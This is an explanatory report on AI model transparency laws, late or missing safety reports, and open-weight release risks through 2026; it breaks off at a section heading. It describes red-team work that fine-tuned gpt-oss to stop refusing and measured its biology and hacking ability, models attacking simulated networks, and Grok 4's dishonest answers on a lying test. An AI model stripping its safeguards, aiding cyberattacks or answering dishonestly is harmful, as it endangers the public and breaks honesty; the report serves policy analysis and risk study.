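In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report would cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

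The commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments covered nearly every leading model of 2025. If it meant the date of each release, a company had committed to publish a report only for a model more powerful than any already available.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI among them, although it had not joined the White House commitments. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety measures. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial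 secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they would still share more detail with their home governments. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that they also agreed to explain whether outsiders such as governments helped assess a model's risks.

### Three releases in 2025

| Model | First public access | First card | Fuller report |
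|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as "experimental" | 16 April, 22 days later | 9 May, 45 days after release; a technical report in June |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None planned | None planned |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Dated 20 August, 42 days later | The same card |

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google's policy was to publish one technical report per model family. Gülen (2025) noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google did so only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

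Critics answered that an experimental label does not make a model less risky to the people already using it. Google was advertising the model as its best and making it widely available to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested that the report was late and thin because Google either had released the model before finishing the safety tests or was holding back the results until all its users had access. The first would be worse, but the second would let a company delay a report indefinitely by keeping a popular model in preview.

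In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google then said that the UK's AI Security Institute had been one of the testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had not answered when Fortune asked about this in April.

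OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no card with GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, and two of them, o3 and o4-mini, came out with a safety report two days later. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The dispute arises partly because the 2023 commitments do not make clear whether they cover a model like GPT-4.1, which was stronger than the models of 2023 but not the strongest of 2025.

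xAI gave no reason and did not answer Fortune's questions. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the missing report "reckless" and asked whether the tests had been done properly. He also pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI acknowledged this and changed the model's instructions.

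### What the late reports contained

The April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed tests for dangerous capabilities among its methods but gave no results for them. Most of its safety figures were changes relative to an older model, such as a fall of 3.6 percentage points in text answers that broke Google's rules.

Google added the missing results on 9 May. Its safety framework defines critical levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each level to give Google time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, but it had reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. On one set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy problems, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google said it would test models more often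 and speed up its safeguards. Companies defending their networks against such attacks could not have learned of the alert until 45 days after attackers got access to the model.

The two versions of the card are also hard to compare. For the March model, Google first reported a 3.6-point fall in rule-breaking text answers and a 12.6-point improvement in following instructions safely. In the later version, it reported 7.0 and 4.3 points for the same model, and explained that it had changed its tests.

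xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contained more striking results. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 answered 60% to 71% of the text questions in a virology test correctly, while human experts scored 22.1%. It also beat experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. xAI had put filters in place against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. High scores on such tests don't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, but they are the kind of finding that public reports are meant to disclose.

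Publishing late also makes it harder to know which version of a product the figures describe. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests in its main tests, and attributed much of this to a refusal policy in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, found that xAI had apparently added this policy in late August. If so, the low rate describes Grok 4 about six weeks after launch, and users in July had a less protected model.

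### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 follows those recommendations, and an analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

The law covers foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is roughly 300 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

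A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

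Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The required assessments therefore do not cover bias or ordinary fraud, although the White House commitments had included bias.

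Developers may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. Reports published at a model's release can leave these risks out.

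If SB 53 had applied in 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its report by 25 March. The April card probably would not have been enough, since it gave no results for the dangerous-capability tests, but the May card might have been. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would not have mattered, because the law's threshold is based on computing power, not on how a model compares with its rivals. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had used, so outsiders could not have worked out whether it had to publish a report.

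### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version, signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The grounds for redaction follow California's.

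The two laws differ more in what they require after release. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must register, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration by November.

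The amendment also lowered the fines. The original Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *New York's RAISE Act*, published by Mondaq, reports that the governor wanted $1 million and $3 million instead. The final law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers will need an annual independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first such requirement in any American state. In California and New York, a company can meet the release-day rules with results that no outsider has examined, as long as it discloses how much outside evaluators were involved.

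### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the EU threshold.

The Act states general duties, and the Code of Practice published by the Commission in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

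Developers that sign the Code fill in a Model Documentation Form with facts such as the model's size, architecture, training data and energy use. The form includes much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, but developers don't have to publish it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it, and companies that build products on the model can ask for the parts meant for them. The Act does require all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

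For a model with systemic risk, the company also writes a Model Report on the risks it assessed, its tests and safeguards, and why it considers the model safe enough to release. It must send this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

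The AI Office sees the Model Report without redactions, except where national-security law requires them. The developer publishes a summarised version only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

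### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose a California company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the whole EU Code. On Monday 1 February 2027 it launches the model as a free "preview" for anyone in the United States or the EU who registers.

| Due | Document | Who receives it | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations, so months before launch | Notice of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | EU |
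| Before launch | Safety framework | The public | California, New York |
| Before launch | Registration as a large developer | New York's new office | New York |
| 1 February 2027 | Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | The public | California, New York |
| 1 February 2027 | Summary of training data | The public | EU |
| 1 February 2027 | Model Documentation Form | AI Office, and in part companies building on the model, on request | EU |
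| 1 February 2027, or 22 February after an interim report | Model Report | AI Office | EU |
| 2028 | First annual audit | Independent auditor | Illinois |

The company can write one system card for California and New York. Illinois's similar law also applies by February. If the company changes its framework on launch day, it must send the new version to the AI Office by 8 February and, for California, publish it with a justification by 3 March.

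Calling the model a preview would probably not delay any of these dates. Under the AI Act, a model is on the market once the company supplies it for use in the course of business, even free of charge. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Sending the model to a few testing firms would fall under that exception. The company might argue that a public preview is also evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if most people were using the model for schoolwork or programming.

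If the company published nothing, California could seek $1 million (0.05% of the company's annual revenue). The maximum fine in the EU would be $60 million. None of the four regimes requires government approval before a model is released. The US government gets access to some models before release under a separate, officially voluntary framework.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission could not impose fines under the AI Act's rules until 2 August 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force.

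In July 2026 Forkast, a news site, reported that SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, had released Grok 4.5 without a model card. A missing card does not necessarily violate California's law, because a developer can publish the required information in another document, and the law applies only above the computing threshold. Still, the state's attorney general can now go to court over a missing card, whereas California could not even have examined one when Grok 4 came out a year earlier.

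### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A large developer in California must follow its own safety framework, so when it weakens the framework, it also reduces its own legal obligations. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how well companies explain such changes. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and counted a change as material if, for example, it altered a threshold or replaced "must" with "may". For each material change, Zhu asked whether people who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

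xAI had made four of the revisions and published no account of any of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies did not mention 118 of these (30%) at all. They mentioned another 134 (34%) too vaguely for readers to tell what had changed or whether the commitment had become weaker. Readers could therefore identify only about a third of the changes from the companies' accounts.

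Across all twelve revisions, companies changed 306 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of them (75%). They did not explain 70% of the changes that made commitments weaker, compared with 52% of those that made them stronger.

Google DeepMind had defined one danger level by how much a model speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later replaced that figure with a reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, but then made outside testing optional. It did not mention this in its list of twelve changes.

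Anthropic published redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, which contained 86 material changes, and it did not clearly explain 58 of them. One of those changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the classification behind these figures and all the repeat checks, and no person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The models mostly agreed on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but often disagreed on whether it had announced the change clearly or only vaguely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. An unexplained change also does not prove concealment, because people writing a summary may remember the new rules they worked on and overlook a sentence that a colleague deleted.

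The laws do not require developers to list every commitment they change. California requires them to justify material changes, and the EU Code requires them to explain how and why the framework changed, but in both cases they can describe the changes in broad themes. The rate of unclear or missing explanations was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made any difference. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since the company already has both versions of the framework.

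### Whether the required documents are useful

The case for binding duties rests largely on what happened in 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed public commitments, but each published safety reports late or not at all, sometimes without giving a reason, and governments could not penalize them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, concludes that voluntary industry codes rarely lead to real accountability without audits or sanctions, because companies put speed to market first. A legal deadline also keeps a company that delays a launch to finish its report from losing time to a rival that skips the report.

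The objection is that companies will meet the deadline with documents that tell readers very little. Google's April card came out under public pressure and still left out the most important results. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but the company chooses the tests and writes the framework that defines an acceptable result. xAI's framework, for example, set a limit of 50% dishonest answers on MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie. Grok 4 passed with 43%, so a law that makes xAI follow this framework does little to make Grok honest.

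Even a weak result is more useful to the public when a company has to publish it. Researchers could criticise the 50% limit because xAI had disclosed both the limit and the score. SB 53 also makes it riskier to mislead readers, since the state can penalise a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Publication does less to reveal tests that a company never ran or ran badly. An expert who can see the unredacted results is more likely to notice these problems, so the EU's Model Reports and Illinois's audits are more promising than another public summary. Their value will depend on whether the AI Office and the auditors have the skill and independence to challenge a developer.

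The computing thresholds also miss some capable models. V3-Base, the model underlying DeepSeek's R1, used about 37 billion weights for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the same estimate as for GPT-3, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. California's law would therefore not have required a transparency report from DeepSeek, despite R1's success on Arena. A lower threshold would catch more such models, but also many weaker ones whose developers have less money to spend on compliance. The EU can partly address this case by case, because the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

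## Checks before the weights of gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro were published

A developer can't strengthen a model's safeguards after publishing the weights, so it has to look for dangerous abilities beforehand. Google could still strengthen the safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Pro after release, because it ran the model on its own servers. People had already been using that model for six weeks when Google reported, in May 2025, that it had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that anyone could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the effect.

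According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

Users can also remove the safeguards. A developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

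The cost of hardware keeps some people from running the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Loading them takes 20 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 at $25,000 each, though an attacker can rent processors by the hour instead of buying them.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by sending the model harmful requests and counting how often it refused. The researchers objected that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

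According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the larger gpt-oss model up to "High" capability, a level defined in its safety framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

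The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model worse at general tests. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

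The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below the High level, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

Testing only the released model can be misleading, as the biology results show. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts' score of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

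The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three biology tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding errors. Its clearest lead was on a new troubleshooting test, which used scientists' write-ups of procedures that could not be found online. Even the original gpt-oss beat the other open models on that test.

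Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, although gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk being noticed on someone else's live system.

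OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not expect it to advance the frontier significantly. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Outside review and the remaining doubts

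SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. These results are somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which gpt-oss was mostly behind o3. SecureBio and the evaluator METR also gave feedback on the study, but OpenAI did all the retraining and decided to release the model.

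The researchers did not retrain the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore overstates how much danger gpt-oss added, which strengthens the claim that it added little. The comparison is less useful for judging how dangerous open models had already become.

The study also may not have found the worst case for gpt-oss. Its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were simple. Systems that divide work among several copies of a model might have done better. The study covered only two fields, and most of its biology tests used harmless tasks as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Techniques for getting more out of a model also improve over time, and people will be able to apply them to gpt-oss because its weights will remain available.

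An attacker might also train gpt-oss on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The filtering had roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI had not done this for its closed model o4-mini, which did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have been weaker than o4-mini in biology, but it was not. Wallace and colleagues suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by putting the texts back. The result also means that removing them had provided little protection.

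### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 with much more training in tasks such as programming. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot increased this training. The company traced the ability to security material mixed into general training texts and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

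It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Moonshot ran the same test on a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material left in. Constantin (2026) reported the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

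| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version with the material had scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal erased fewer than ten of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from general programming skill, or from security material that the filter missed. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand how a program works and where it breaks, and fixing bugs requires the same understanding. Filtering can therefore weaken a strong programming model's hacking ability, but this result suggests that most of the ability would remain.

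The 81% score is for the model as Moonshot released it. OpenAI's study tested the effects of further training, which an attacker could also use on K3.1 Pro to try to restore the security training. The version that scored 90.5% gives a rough idea of what a well-funded attacker might regain.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that the release helps defenders, for instance when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's scores support part of its argument. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which it would have beaten without the removal.

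### The days between launch and weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

ExploitBench tested K3 on writing attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 had solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, which requires the same outcome, so that test is probably easier, and K3.1 Pro's 81% on it may overstate how well the model would do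 against a target like Chrome.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into small, poorly defended networks if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

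The interval before K3's weights came out gave outsiders time to publish a useful warning but no power over the release. Moonshot published the weights on the date it had promised.

K3.1 Pro followed a similar timetable. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI offered the model immediately through its apps and API and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It published them that day. Moonshot does not appear to have said what the twelve-day wait was for, and no government assessment of K3.1 Pro seems to have come out during it. A developer could use such a wait to see how people misuse the hosted model, and cancel the release of the weights if necessary. Twelve days is short for this, since Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks.

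### The open letter in defence of open weights

Kimi K3's launch set off a political dispute in the United States. A White House official accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling Anthropic's, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. Reports around 20 July said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

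Four days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Arena, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft guided it.

The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace. It still argues for allowing open weights, partly because a hospital or small company can adapt an open model to its own work, keep its data in-house and avoid paying frontier prices for simple tasks. Such users also don't depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw the model. Shortly before the letter, American export controls had forced Anthropic to take its closed Fable and Mythos models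 offline for nearly three weeks.

On safety, the signers argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of similar strength to find and fix weaknesses first. Many independent researchers can examine an open model, including its internal workings, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders never see. If a few closed models run much of the economy, a flaw or a break-in at one company could affect everyone at once.

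Defenders can already use strong closed models through an API, so the argument is most convincing where a closed model is too expensive, refuses legitimate security work, or would require sending confidential data to another company. Many signers also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models.

OpenAI and Google were not among the first signers but joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the same letter. Signing committed them to very little, because the letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", and companies can support that while keeping their own best models closed, as OpenAI and Google do.

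### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios. Some people accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that the company had never called for such a ban. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

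Amodei also thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI, which could happen whether or not that government's models were open. He proposed limiting China's access to advanced chips, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

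He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years at best. He wanted such questions settled by tests before release, not by assumptions in either direction. This is the best case for restricting some open models, because a developer that misjudges a model can correct the mistake only if it hasn't published the weights.

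Critics were suspicious of Anthropic's motives because its business depends on closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones. They told Axios that distillation is a standard part of AI development, and that Anthropic was in an awkward position to criticise it after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

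Amodei proposed compulsory testing, not the blanket ban that Anthropic was accused of wanting. Such testing can still keep a model off the market, and it would probably be harder for open models to pass. A fair test of an open model would have to cover what people could do after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI's study did, whereas the developer of a closed model can rely on filters and monitoring. Amodei spoke favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. An exemption would answer part of the objection about large companies, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold.

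Testing in only one country would also leave a large gap. In October the two strongest open models in Moonshot's hacking comparison were Chinese, and American rules cannot stop people from downloading them in other countries. Amodei accepted that testing would need to be global to be effective, and thought China might agree to cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too.

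### New open models from Meta and Amazon

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept Muse Spark closed at launch. On 10 August 2026, it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a single computer (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*).

On 15 October, Meta released the Muse Spark weights it had promised. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2.

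Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing its weights and said the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The extra training may discourage casual misuse, but a user with the weights can train it away, so the result against the thresholds matters more. How much that result shows about the risk of publishing the weights depends on whether Meta also tested a version retrained to remove the safety training. Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

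Amazon followed on 1 December with the weights of its model Ergo.

### How long closed models stay ahead

Publishing an open model gives attackers little new if an equally capable one is already available, but a model far more capable than existing open ones may give them abilities that only closed models had offered, without the closed models' safeguards. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much risk each release adds and how long closed models stay ahead of open ones.

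In July 2026, shortly before Kimi K3's weights were published, AISI estimated how far closed models led open ones in hacking. It looked for the older closed model whose results an open model matched, then compared their release dates. It used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
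| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's weak result on the simulated network falls outside the new range, so the estimate mainly describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two. AISI gave more weight to the short tasks because it had far more of them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried to maximize their performance. The open models were also cheaper to use. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

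This method measures how far open models have lagged behind closed ones in the past, and the gap could change. The closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the delay had stayed the same, an open model would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models in July, and Moonshot's published results for K3.1 Pro come from a different test, so they can't show whether it had caught up.

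The size of the added risk depends on which model a developer compares its own with. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17. A developer that compares its model only with the latest open one may never find an increase in risk large enough to stop a release. The same problem arose with GPT-2's successive versions. Wallace and colleagues warned that risk could reach dangerous levels this way over a series of open releases, and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

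OpenAI set an absolute limit by testing whether gpt-oss could reach the High level. Moonshot's stated principle only requires an open model to stay behind closed ones, so if closed models became able to do something catastrophic, it would allow an open model to do the same a few months later.

A few months can be enough to prepare for some dangers. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models, although many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Amodei estimates that defences against a new biological weapon would take years, so a lead of four to seven months would help little. AISI's figure covers only hacking, but its older *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, which would also be too short.

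## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organisations early access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of putting it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. Anthropic wanted to use its lead of a few months to let these organisations fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company publicly released a version with extra safeguards. On 12 June the US government forced it to withdraw both that version and the one for selected partners.

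### From internal use to Project Glasswing

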